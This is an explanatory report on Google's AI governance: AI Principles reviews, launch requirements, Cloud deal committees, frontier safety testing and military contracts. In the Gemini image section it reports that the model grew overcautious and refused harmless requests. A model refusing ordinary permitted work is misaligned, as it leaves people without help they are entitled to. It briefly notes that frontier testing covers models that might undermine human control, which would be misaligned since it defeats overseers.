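# How Google reviews AI launches and deals, and how those reviews connect to its frontier safety evaluations

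## Google's AI Principles and the bodies that apply them

Google reviews its artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release under two sets of rules. The AI Principles, a charter Google published in June 2018 and rewrote in February 2025, cover all of its AI work, including research projects, consumer products and contracts with customers. The Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, covers only severe dangers from the most capable models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Who reviews a release and what they check for depends first on what Google is releasing.

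### Models, products and deals

A model is the trained system itself, such as Gemini 3, which Google and its customers can use for many purposes. A product is something people use that runs on a model, such as the Chrome browser feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites. A deal is a contract with a customer. Deals matter here mostly at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations, because it sometimes builds custom AI for a customer instead of selling its standard products.

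Google reviews models, applications and deals separately. Its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes the current process for models and applications. A "Launch Review forum" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Application launches, which are far more numerous, go through the company's launch infrastructure, central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. The source for deals is older. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes a committee of four senior executives at Google Cloud who judged proposals for custom AI work and had to agree unanimously.

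Keeping the review routes separate makes sense because risks enter at different points. When Google let Gemini act inside Chrome, it required the software to get the user's confirmation before buying anything, posting on social media or using a password. A test of the model alone cannot show whether that safeguard works, because the safeguard is part of the browser. Such a test also cannot show much about whether a contract to score loan applicants would lead to discrimination against them.

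Google can also limit a release to certain users. In September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public and restricted who could use it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A model may therefore pass review for some users but not yet for others.

### Project Maven and the 2018 text

Google published its AI Principles after employees protested a military contract. The company had developed AI that analyzed drone footage for the US military under a Pentagon program called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. According to Associated Press' *Google rules out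 using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018), Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on June 7, Pichai published the Principles. Google dates its first work on an ethical charter to 2017, so a draft may well have existed when the petition started, but the protest is the best explanation for the timing of the Principles and for the space they give to weapons and the military.

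In that text Google undertook to assess AI applications against seven objectives:

1. Social benefit. Google goes ahead where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. No unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability or belief.
3. Safety, through cautious design and, in appropriate cases, tests in constrained environments and monitoring after release.
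4. Accountability to people, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, and with the AI under human direction and control.
5. Privacy, including notice, consent and control over the use of data.
6. Scientific excellence, which takes in both rigorous methods and the sharing of knowledge.
7. Availability for uses that accord with the Principles.

The last objective came with four factors for reviewers to consider when judging a likely use: the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its effects, and the nature of Google's involvement. The fourth factor distinguished between general-purpose tools, tools that Google integrated for a customer, and custom solutions, so the principles themselves separated products from deals.

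Google also named four application areas that it would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

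The wording of these apparent bans left Google some discretion. The entry on overall harm let Google proceed despite a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it, so reviewers had to weigh the two, much as under the first objective. The entry on weapons depended on what a technology was mainly for, so it did not cover software that helped an army recruit, and in the same post Google promised to continue military work in areas such as recruitment, cybersecurity and search and rescue. Unlike the objectives, though, the list gave reviewers categories, which ruled out a missile guidance system however large its claimed benefits.

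Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) still included the list, alongside a sentence that was not in the 2018 post or the 2021 update: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### The February 2025 rewrite

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the whole text of its principles with a new version, *AI Principles*, which has three headings. Under "Bold innovation", the company commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to using it for science and practical problems. "Responsible development and deployment" covers human oversight, safety research, testing, monitoring, privacy and security. "Collaborative progress, together" covers tools and research that help others build with AI.

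The new text drops the four excluded areas and does not mention weapons or surveillance. The 2018 text used international law and human rights to define things that Google would not build. The new text lists them, along with "user goals" and "social responsibility", among the standards with which the company's oversight and due diligence should align.

The current principles also differ from the earlier version in smaller ways. They include only "feedback mechanisms" in place of the promise of explanation and appeal, and they no longer mention notice and consent. Avoiding unfair bias used to be a separate objective with a list of the characteristics at stake, but it is now mentioned at the end of a sentence about design and testing. The current version also adds respect for intellectual property.

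Google gave several reasons for the change in *Responsible AI*, the post that announced it. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks, so there were now common standards to build on. Google also saw a global competition for leadership in AI and thought democracies should win it, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

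Google did not mention in the post the exclusions it had just removed. The passage on national security is the most likely explanation for their removal, but that is an inference, since Google did not connect the two. Google did say that its product policies and terms of use still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones. It also said it would consider whether an engagement needs bespoke research and development or relies on widely available technology. This consideration is close to the old factor about Google's involvement, but it appears only in the post, not in the Principles.

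The revision mostly changed the arguments a reviewer can make against a proposal. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer who thought a proposal was a weapon needed no further argument. Under the current text, the reviewer has to show that the benefits do not substantially outweigh the risks, or that the work conflicts with international law or human rights, and colleagues can disagree in good faith about either.

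### Who applies the Principles

Six months after publishing the Principles, Google reported that it had set up a formal structure of three groups to assess new projects, products and deals. A responsible innovation team handled daily operations and first assessments. Its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from around Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its applications. A council of senior executives took the most difficult cases. For each product or deal, reviewers considered the best and worst possible outcomes, how likely each was, and how large and severe its effects would be.

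By 2021 this had become what Google called a three-tiered governance structure. The central team had started with half a dozen full-time employees, but hundreds of people across dozens of teams now took part in some way, and several named committees had their own specialties.

The table shows those two descriptions alongside the one from February 2026. A dash means Google did not name or describe the body in that year's account of its review structure.

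| Body | What it does | December 2018 | 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation team | Runs reviews from day to day and supports other teams | Named | Named, with a central review committee | – |
| Senior experts | Give technical and subject advice | Described | Expert teams in the second tier | – |
| Council of senior executives | Decides the hardest cases and those that affect several products | Described, without a name | Named as the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) | – |
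| Specialists inside product teams | Supply expertise in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety | – | Described as the first tier | – |
| Google Cloud's Responsible AI Product Review Committee | Reviews AI products that Cloud builds | – | Named | – |
| Google Cloud's Responsible AI Deal Review Committee | Reviews custom AI work for customers at an early stage | – | Named | – |
| Health Ethics Committee | Advises and decides on ethical issues in health products and research | – | Named | – |
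| Privacy Advisory Council | Reviews all projects for privacy concerns | – | Named | – |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | – | – | Named |
| Central expert risk reviews and application launch forums | Review launches of applications | – | – | Described |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises management and Alphabet's board on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | – | – | Named |

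No name appears in all three columns. The executive council is first named in 2021. It is missing from the 2026 column, as are the Responsible Innovation team and both Cloud committees. However, the 2026 account of the forums is one paragraph in a report for general readers, so a body that Google left out may still be meeting. The table also does not include an external advisory group that Google planned in 2018 to complement the internal reviewers. Neither of the later accounts includes such a group.

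In 2023 Google was moving its AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system it uses to manage all kinds of risk. It carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews that year, more than double the previous number, including a little over 100 in the first six months. Most of the reviews concerned generative AI being added to products and services.

The newest column is also at least partly out of date. In late August 2026, Google was about to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some people at Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

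### A separate set of rules for severe risks

Google tests its most powerful models, which it calls "frontier" models, under a separate set of rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The current version came out on April 17, 2026. It covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It also covers models that speed up AI research itself and models that might undermine human control. Staff test each model against capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but Google does not name a committee. Google DeepMind uses the Framework alongside the AI Principles and leaves other risks to the company's wider safety practices, while Google's web page *Our AI Principles* describes the Principles as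 informing the Framework.

### What outsiders can see

Most of the public evidence about these reviews comes from Google. The company publishes the rules, and since 2019 it has published an annual progress report on how it applies them. It also issues model cards, which are short documents on an individual model's creation, function and intended use, and it sometimes issues much longer safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate parts on misuse, loss of control and tests by independent outsiders. Journalists have reported much of what Google would not volunteer, such as the resignations over Maven and the unease about the 2026 reorganization.

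The rules establish what Google has committed to, and a safety report is evidence of what its testers found in one model. Progress reports are more useful for learning how the review process is supposed to work than how well it worked, because Google chooses which cases to describe. When Google announced its first 100 or so reviews in 2018, it described three: one that had raised no conflict with the Principles, one in which the team modified its research, and one in which Google held a product back. The files of individual reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot look up what reviewers objected to in a particular product or who approved it.

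## Reviewing a product or research launch

Google has described its AI Principles reviews in enough detail to trace a project through them, at least as they worked from 2018 to about 2023. *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary from Google, divides a review into four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Google adds that every review is different.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes one example, the review of a dataset from the Google Translate team. Spanish often leaves out pronouns that English needs, so software that translates one sentence at a time may have to guess whether a person is "he" or "she". The researchers collected Wikipedia biographies, where the person's gender is clear, to measure how often translation software guesses wrong.

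### The four steps

At intake, a team asked the central Responsible Innovation team for a review, mainly through an internal website that also held case studies and guidance. Reviewers also looked through a pipeline of new research papers, product ideas and other projects. They then identified the principles relevant to each case. The translation researchers requested both a review and fairness testing themselves. Their project raised questions about unfair bias, accountability and scientific excellence.

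Teams could get help earlier than this. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says that a team starting on a model, dataset or product feature could bring questions to experts during office hours. It could also ask for testing by ProFair, a central group that tries to make AI products produce unfair results. The formal review came later, before launch, and in Google's wording a team "can request" one. A team that saw nothing wrong with its project might therefore never have asked for a review. Google closed this gap for generative AI in 2023, when it reported that it reviewed every such project.

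During analysis, reviewers considered how large the possible benefits and harms were and how far they would spread. They called in specialists as needed. *AI Governance reviews and operations*, Google's web page about the central team, lists experts in machine-learning fairness, security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences. For cultural context, reviewers turned to employee resource groups, which are associations of staff with a shared background.

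These specialists ask different questions about the same product. With a voice assistant, for example, a fairness specialist might test whether it understands some accents worse than others. A privacy specialist would ask who can listen to the recordings, and a security specialist would ask whether an attacker could steal them. A human rights specialist might ask what a repressive government could do with them. The translation dataset mostly needed a fairness review. Reviewers and testers examined why the researchers had chosen Wikipedia, whether women and men appeared equally often, and how well the data covered non-Western names. The researchers had drawn on biographies of people from 90 countries, but they acknowledged that Wikipedia had fewer biographies of non-binary people.

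Reviewers also applied precedents, a method Google compares to case law. Google's own example is its decision, made by December 2018, not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service to other developers until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. A reviewer who later received a similar proposal could start from that decision. Precedents save time and make it less likely that two teams will get different answers to the same question. But any mistake in the original decision also carries over to later ones, and outsiders cannot point it out because they cannot read the decision.

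The central team sometimes turned its experience into a written test. In 2022 it was piloting one for surveillance, which the Principles at the time ruled out where it violated internationally accepted norms. According to Google, reviewers first looked at the end use, such as whether the surveillance was targeted or indiscriminate and whether it took place at home, at work or in public. They then considered whether the user was a government, a company or an individual. Finally, they worked out the likely effects and suitable safeguards, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. Any acceptable use had to meet at least four human rights standards: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers applied the test to Dynamic World, a dataset that maps global land cover from satellite images in near real time, and found that its social benefit outweighed the potential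 for harm.

At the decision step, the reviewers determined whether a project should go ahead. If the project might affect several products, the ATRC, the council of senior executives, decided instead. Either group's decision could become a new precedent.

During adjustment, reviewers recommended technical tests, such as checking a model for unfair bias, and suggested ways to reduce harm. They sometimes worked with outside groups. For the land-cover dataset, these were the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, and BSR, which specializes in business and human rights. For the translation dataset, reviewers recommended a data card, a document that explains how a dataset's creators made and tested it. The researchers released the dataset to the public and used it to show that translation models that use surrounding sentences as context made 67% fewer gender errors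 than models that do not.

Much of the adjustment work took place before launch, although Google lists adjustment last in its summary. The land-cover team, for instance, designed several safeguards with its reviewers during the review.

### Rating risk under the 2022 framework

In 2022 the central team adopted an updated risk assessment framework, which gave reviewers a common way to compare projects. Google defines risk in it as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency:

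risk = magnitude of harm × likelihood and frequency

Because risk includes frequency, the size of the audience matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image generator produces a degrading stereotype once in every 10,000 images. A trial in which 1,000 testers make ten images each would produce about one such image, while a general launch in which 100 million people make ten each would produce about 100,000. The risk is 100,000 times as large even though the model is the same and no single image is worse, so reviewers could reasonably approve the trial and refuse the general launch.

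The framework also uses inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards take effect. Google's reviewers used it to measure risks and set priorities. This prevents a team from making its project look less urgent by promising a filter it has not built yet. But reviewers can learn little about the finished product from inherent risk alone. They also need to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and whether the safeguards have caused problems of their own.

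The framework came with a harms taxonomy, which classified the ways AI systems can hurt people, to help reviewers think of possible harms. Social scientists, researchers, engineers and managers of Google's AI ethics programs developed it from academic, government and nonprofit work and from hundreds of analyses from Google's own reviews and consultations. Because it was compiled from existing work, it is most reliable for harms that somebody has already encountered. In its report for 2023, Google gives examples of what reviewers looked for, including stereotypes, misinformation and poor product experiences.

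Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google's example is an AI system that helps doctors diagnose disease. The system may raise questions about fairness or privacy, but if Google withholds it, patients who could have been diagnosed earlier won't be. A review that ignored this harm would be biased toward refusal. But the harm of withholding the system is the same as the benefit of launching it, so a reviewer who counts both will lean too far toward launching.

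One of the framework's stated aims was to develop clearer standards of acceptable risk. The formula can help reviewers rank two projects, but it does not set such a standard, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How often reviewers said no

According to Google's 2022 post, a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval. Google's report for the same year listed a "more holistic rework" instead of non-approval, so some projects that failed a review probably came back later in a different form.

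In December 2018 Google reported that most of its first 100 or so cases fit the Principles, and that it had modified some and held back a small number. One modified project was research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading software. The team explained more clearly how the software could help people with disabilities and which limits of the model made misuse less likely. In 2022 Google wrote that reviewers approved most cases for launch if the teams applied their suggestions. Google did not publish the share of cases with each outcome, but conditional approval seems to have been the usual result, and outright refusal was probably rare.

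Teams that expect a refusal may drop or change an idea before the review, so a low refusal rate would not show that reviewers were lenient. The conditions reviewers attach to approvals are more informative. Google names two common ones, which are fairness testing with people from a range of backgrounds and publishing a data card or model card. The number of reviews that led to one of these cards rose by 68% in a year. Fairness testing is a much stronger condition because it can uncover a defect that the team then has to fix, whereas a card warns later users about a defect and leaves it in place. An outsider who learns only that reviewers approved a product "with conditions" cannot tell whether the team redesigned the product or only documented it.

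### Imagen and LaMDA

In the review of Imagen, reviewers set a strict rule, loosened it after a test and still refused a public release. Imagen and a related model, Parti, generated pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that letting users freely generate images of people could lead to deepfakes, violent or pornographic images and harmful stereotypes. At first Google blocked all images of people, even in internal testing.

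Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could already draw people. Researchers looked for a safe way to allow some images of people. They generated 20,000 images of human faces and checked whether existing face-recognition software could pick out the photorealistic ones, which might resemble a real person. Google reported that the software worked well on generated images but gave no error rate. It then allowed pictures of people as long as they contained no photorealistic face.

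The new rule reduced the risk of deepfakes but didn't address stereotypes, because a cartoon can be as demeaning as a photograph. In a preliminary assessment, Google found that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It also found social and cultural biases in pictures of activities, events and objects. Researchers had done less work on measuring social bias in image generators than in other image software, so Google could not easily tell how bad the problem was. It decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

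The review worked well in that case. Competition was part of the pressure to loosen the rule, but Google relaxed it only for deepfakes, the harm it had tested, and did not treat success there as evidence about bias.

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a Google model for open-ended conversation. By the end of 2022, it had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. Google was worried about fairness, factual accuracy and anthropomorphization, the tendency of people to see human traits in a machine. Alongside the reviews, Google tested the model's quality, its safety and whether its statements had a basis in fact. People outside Google could try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an online space for experimental applications, and Google mentions that launch as one that needed several reviews.

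Google did not list the eleven reviews or explain what each one added. The most likely reason for the number is that each new use of a general-purpose model raises new questions. A limited demonstration that talks about gardening carries different risks from a general assistant with millions of users, even if both run on LaMDA. A claim that a model "passed review" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which use was reviewed.

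### The Gemini images of people

By 2023 Google had become more willing to generate realistic images of people. In its report for that year, Google said its reviewers had weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality pictures to promote their work. The reviewers agreed to allow photorealistic images of people, with strict testing and safeguards such as filters.

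In early February 2024 Google added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini app. About three weeks later it suspended images of people after a wave of criticism, including from Elon Musk, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app apparently would not generate images of white people.

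Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The feature ran on Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google had held back in 2022. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate, such as those about a particular historical setting. Over time, he wrote, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

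Raghavan did not mention an AI Principles review. One probably happened, because Google said it reviewed all generative AI projects in 2023, but Google has not confirmed it for this feature. We can still ask which of the four steps should have caught the fault.

The failure more likely occurred in analysis than at intake, since reviewers had been thinking about images of people since at least 2022. As Google described the discussion, reviewers concentrated on deepfakes and misinformation, with no mention of historical accuracy. The risk framework may also have misdirected them. Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, which here was the problem Google had found in Imagen, a model that showed too many light-skinned people. The tuning that Raghavan described was a safeguard against that sort of result, but it created the opposite error, which reviewers could see only by examining the model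 after tuning.

Adjustment, the step at which reviewers ask for tests, is therefore the step that most clearly should have caught the first fault. Reviewers needed to have the tuned product tested on ordinary requests for images of people in specific times and places. Users found the problem within three weeks. Google had experience with adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but a tester looking for racist images could easily miss a fault that appears when the product is tuned to avoid them. Raghavan's promise of "extensive testing" before the feature came back also suggests that Google saw testing as the weak point.

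It is harder to tell when the second fault arose, because Raghavan's phrase "over time" could refer to development or to the period after launch. If the model became too cautious during development, a final round of tests should have revealed it. If the change came after launch, no earlier review could have revealed it, and Google needed to keep testing the live product.

Google was also reorganizing the Responsible Innovation team around this time. Jen Gennai, its founder and leader, left that role in January 2024, according to OODA Loop, a news site relaying other reporting. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, which handles abuse and harmful content on Google's services. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form. Despite the timing, there is no public evidence that the reorganization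 affected the Gemini feature, and Google may have finished reviewing it before Gennai left.

### From individual reviews to launch requirements

Google had meanwhile been reviewing more projects each year. It reported more than 100 reviews by December 2018, "hundreds" in 2022 and more than 500 in 2023, or about ten a week. Bringing ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists together to discuss each case is hard at that pace.

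These counts are only a rough guide to the workload. In its 2022 post, Google also referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. If, as Google reported, the 2023 total was more than double the 2022 total, there were probably fewer than 300 reviews in 2022, and it seems unlikely that the earlier years added up to thousands. The larger figure may have included informal consultations, or reviews by separate committees in areas such as Cloud and health. The LaMDA case also shows that one model can account for many reviews.

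Google responded to the growing numbers by making AI review part of its ordinary controls. In 2022 it moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. In 2023 it based "first-line" reviews of AI on the tools and records of enterprise risk management. In corporate risk management, the first line is usually the people who run an activity and check their own work before specialists or auditors look at it. Google did not say who carried out these reviews, but the term suggests that product teams took on more of the checking.

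Under the 2023 process, Google compared early product designs with existing and expected laws, technical standards and the AI Principles. Teams could then fix problems with extra filters, further work on the model or policy changes. Google gave particular attention to large-scale uses in areas such as government, health, finance, employment and biometrics. It also cataloged common risks of generative AI and the usual remedies, so teams could look up a known problem without waiting for a reviewer.

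Two months after Google suspended Gemini's images, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He also announced that responsible AI teams would move from Google's research division to Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people who build the models.

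A year after the suspension, requirements had become central to how Google described its launch approvals. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) distinguishes between requirements for models and for applications. A model has to meet criteria for safety, privacy and security, and its developers have to filter the training data and document their methods. The requirements for an application depend on what it does and who will use it. An application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to mark the output as AI-generated, such as SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. One open to children may need parental supervision.

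A risk assessment first identifies the applications whose risks are large or new enough to need specialized tests. People still make the launch decision, with executives who have expertise in responsible AI reviewing the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risks. After launch, Google can repeat earlier tests to check that an application still follows its policies. These tests could catch a model that had gradually become too cautious, as Gemini's image generator did.

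In its February 2026 report, Google does not say whether every application goes through the launch infrastructure, a central expert review and a specialized forum, or only some of them. It mentions a Novel AI Testing team, which evaluates new kinds of systems, such as agents that carry out tasks for a user and assistants that draw on personal data.

Google still reviews some research releases individually. In May 2024, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules. Before the release, its developers consulted more than 50 outside experts on how the model might help or harm biosecurity. Google and outside experts assessed the likelihood and impact of the risks and benefits, and compared the model with resources scientists already had, including a public database of protein structures. A council of senior experts inside the company then reviewed the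 assessment. This resembled the older style of review, which makes sense for a single, unusual model in a field where mistakes could be very serious.

### What Google gains and loses by scaling up

Standard requirements make it much less likely that a known risk will be missed. Every team that builds a video generator now has to include a watermark and can plan for it from the start, whereas reviewers who judged each case separately had to remember to ask for one. Standard requirements also let Google cover far more launches. Google puts AI into most of its products, so it could not convene a panel of ethicists for every minor feature, and if it tried, the panel would have little time for the difficult cases.

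The main weakness is that teams can meet only requirements that already exist. The Gemini fault arose from a combination that Google had apparently not planned for, and a team could have followed every rule about violence, sexual content and real people without finding it. Google's content red team does look for unexpected problems. It had carried out more than 150 exercises by the time of the 2025 report and completed more than 350 in 2025 alone. Human testers like these are the best available answer to the problem, but they can examine only some products.

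If the assessment that picks out products for closer attention rates a risky product as routine, the specialists who might have recognized the danger may never see it. This risk is greater if the product team makes the first rating, because the team knows the product best but also wants to launch it. Google could reduce the risk by having central reviewers recheck a random sample of the products rated as routine, but it has not described such a check.

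The reviews may also give fairness less weight than they once did. In 2022 Google described them as assessments of ethical risk, and fairness testing was one of the most common conditions. In the 2025 report it describes launch requirements and tests mostly in terms of safety, privacy and security, and treats reducing unfair bias as a design principle. This could be a change in wording more than in practice, since Google still tested Gemma, its family of openly available models, for harmful portrayals of social groups. But a design principle is easier to neglect under a deadline than a launch requirement, because a team has to show that it has dealt with any risk named in a requirement.

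The change has also made the process harder to follow from outside. Google's accounts of launch review in 2025 and 2026 do not give a number of AI Principles reviews to compare with the 500 in 2023. The red-team figures cannot replace that number because they count tests, and a review was supposed to end with a decision on whether to launch the system.

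## Reviewing a customer deal

When Google launches a model, its reviewers can only consider the uses they expect, and a customer may have others in mind. A bank could take a model that Google approved for summarizing documents and use it to help decide who gets a loan. An army could use the same model to sort intelligence reports on possible targets. Both uses affect people whom the launch reviewers may never have thought about.

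A contract also settles questions that testing a model cannot, such as which uses are banned, whether the customer has a say over the safety filters, and whether Google can see what the customer does with the system. Someone at Google has to examine those terms before signing, because the company may not be able to change them later.

### Google Cloud's two committees

In 2021 Google Cloud split this work between two committees, according to Google's progress update for that year. The Responsible AI Product Review Committee assessed AI products that Cloud built. Reviewers studied the social setting where people would use a product and assessed the product's possible benefits and harms under each of the AI Principles. They then discussed the case live with a committee drawn from different parts of the business, which produced a plan to bring the product into line with the Principles.

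The Responsible AI Deal Review Committee reviewed early-stage custom AI projects for particular customers, beyond Cloud's generally available products. Its four members were senior executives with different functions, and their decisions had to be unanimous.

Requiring unanimity can make approval much less likely. In an invented example, suppose each of four executives would approve 90% of proposals and judges them independently. All four would approve about 66% of proposals (0.9⁴), whereas at least three would approve about 95%. Real executives discuss cases with each other and with colleagues, so their opinions are not independent and the gap would be smaller.

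A single objection did not necessarily block a deal, though. Google wrote that all decisions needed full agreement, presumably including refusals, and that the committee escalated cases as needed. Members who disagreed therefore had to find terms they could all accept or pass the case upward. The rule mainly slowed disputed deals. Delays did less harm because the review came early, when Cloud had probably not promised the customer much.

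Unanimity protects less against a mistake that all four members make. Executives whose business depends on winning contracts may all underestimate the same risk, especially when the customer is large.

### The pause on credit scoring

The two committees worked together most visibly on creditworthiness, or how likely someone is to repay a loan. Google had been concerned since 2017 about algorithmic unfairness in this area. In 2019 the product committee considered whether Cloud should build a product to assess creditworthiness. Google hoped that AI could one day help more people get credit, but the committee concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people because of their gender or race. That would conflict with the principle on unfair bias. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

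After that decision, customers still asked Cloud to build something similar just for them. In 2020 the deal committee evaluated several such proposals, each for its particular use, and turned down many. Later that year, Cloud paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks appropriately. The pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 update.

The pause was a sensible response to a run of similar proposals. If the committee had kept judging each one separately, a customer might eventually have gotten approval by describing the same idea more skillfully. But any lender with a fairer method than the existing ones also had to wait, and Google did not publish a test for when the risks would be low enough to resume.

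The pause also covered only work Google would do for the customer. A bank could presumably still train its own credit model on Cloud's standard machine-learning tools without a deal review.

### Applying the surveillance guidelines to a deal

The surveillance guidelines that Google piloted in 2022 are more useful for reviewing a deal than a launch, because they depend on who will use a system and for what. Reviewers consider the end use first, then the user, then safeguards.

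Suppose a city's transit agency asks Google Cloud to build software that counts people on station platforms from camera footage, so that staff can prevent dangerous crowding. Surveillance of everyone in a public place would normally worry a reviewer, but the agency needs only a headcount and has no reason to identify anyone.

The user is a public body, so the reviewer has to weigh passengers' safety against their privacy and ask whether the police could obtain the footage. Google noted that an emergency can shift this balance, as when governments traced contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also wanted people to be able to find and understand an explanation of any AI surveillance, which here could mean signs at the station.

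Google divided the safeguards into three groups, which it labeled "prevent", "mitigate" and "track":

- To prevent misuse, the contract could require the software to blur faces and could prohibit related uses, such as following one passenger from station to station.
- To mitigate harm, Google could train the agency's staff to interpret the counts and check that the software does not overlook children or wheelchair users.
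- To track the results, Google or an independent organization could check regularly that the agency still uses the software as intended, and passengers could have a way to report misuse.

With those terms, a reviewer could reasonably approve the deal. But if the agency later asks Google to remove the blurring so that the police can find people who traveled to a protest, the reviewer should refuse. The software would be almost the same, but identifying protesters is not necessary to prevent crowding, and searching the footage of every passenger is hard to defend as proportionate.

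Tracking is the hardest safeguard to maintain because it needs the customer's cooperation. Google reported in 2023 that Cloud had a "shared fate" model, in which it gave selected customers safety tools and the customers tested them in line with their own AI principles. That may work well with a careful customer, but it gives Google little protection against one whose principles are looser than Google's.

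### Government and military contracts

Project Nimbus raised the issues in the guidelines but was not an obvious case for the deal committee. In 2021 Google and Amazon won the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defense establishment. Employees protested that the military could use the technology against Palestinians. Google has said that the ministries involved agree to follow its terms of service and that the work is not directed at classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The committee's remit was custom AI, so the contract may have fallen outside it if Google mainly supplies standard services. Google has not published a review of the contract.

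More is publicly known about Google's work for the US military. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google's public-sector business a contract worth up to $200 million, which Kelly (2025) announced in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. Procurement records collected by HigherGov describe it as a two-year prototype agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI signed similar contracts that month.

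The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and military intelligence to logistics. This sounds like the kind of custom work that the deal committee handled in 2021, but there is no public record of whether the committee reviewed the contract.

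Biddle also found that a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a "System Oversight" section, which is fully redacted, and that the released Google documents have no such section. This is weak evidence that Google's contract lacks oversight terms, because OpenAI's section appeared in its papers on classified networks, and the government had yet to produce Google's equivalent papers as of September 2026.

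Military use of Gemini has grown quickly. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that runs on Gemini, had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

### A drone contest and a classified contract

In early 2026 Google withdrew from one military project and expanded another. The first was a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on February 11 the company told the government it would not continue. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

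Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". In *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of the Bloomberg article, a spokesperson says Google wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so reviewers had good reason to see it as weapons work. The records do not show that the review caused the withdrawal, but the review is a more convincing explanation than resourcing, because Google had entered only a few weeks earlier and its staff on the project were disappointed to leave.

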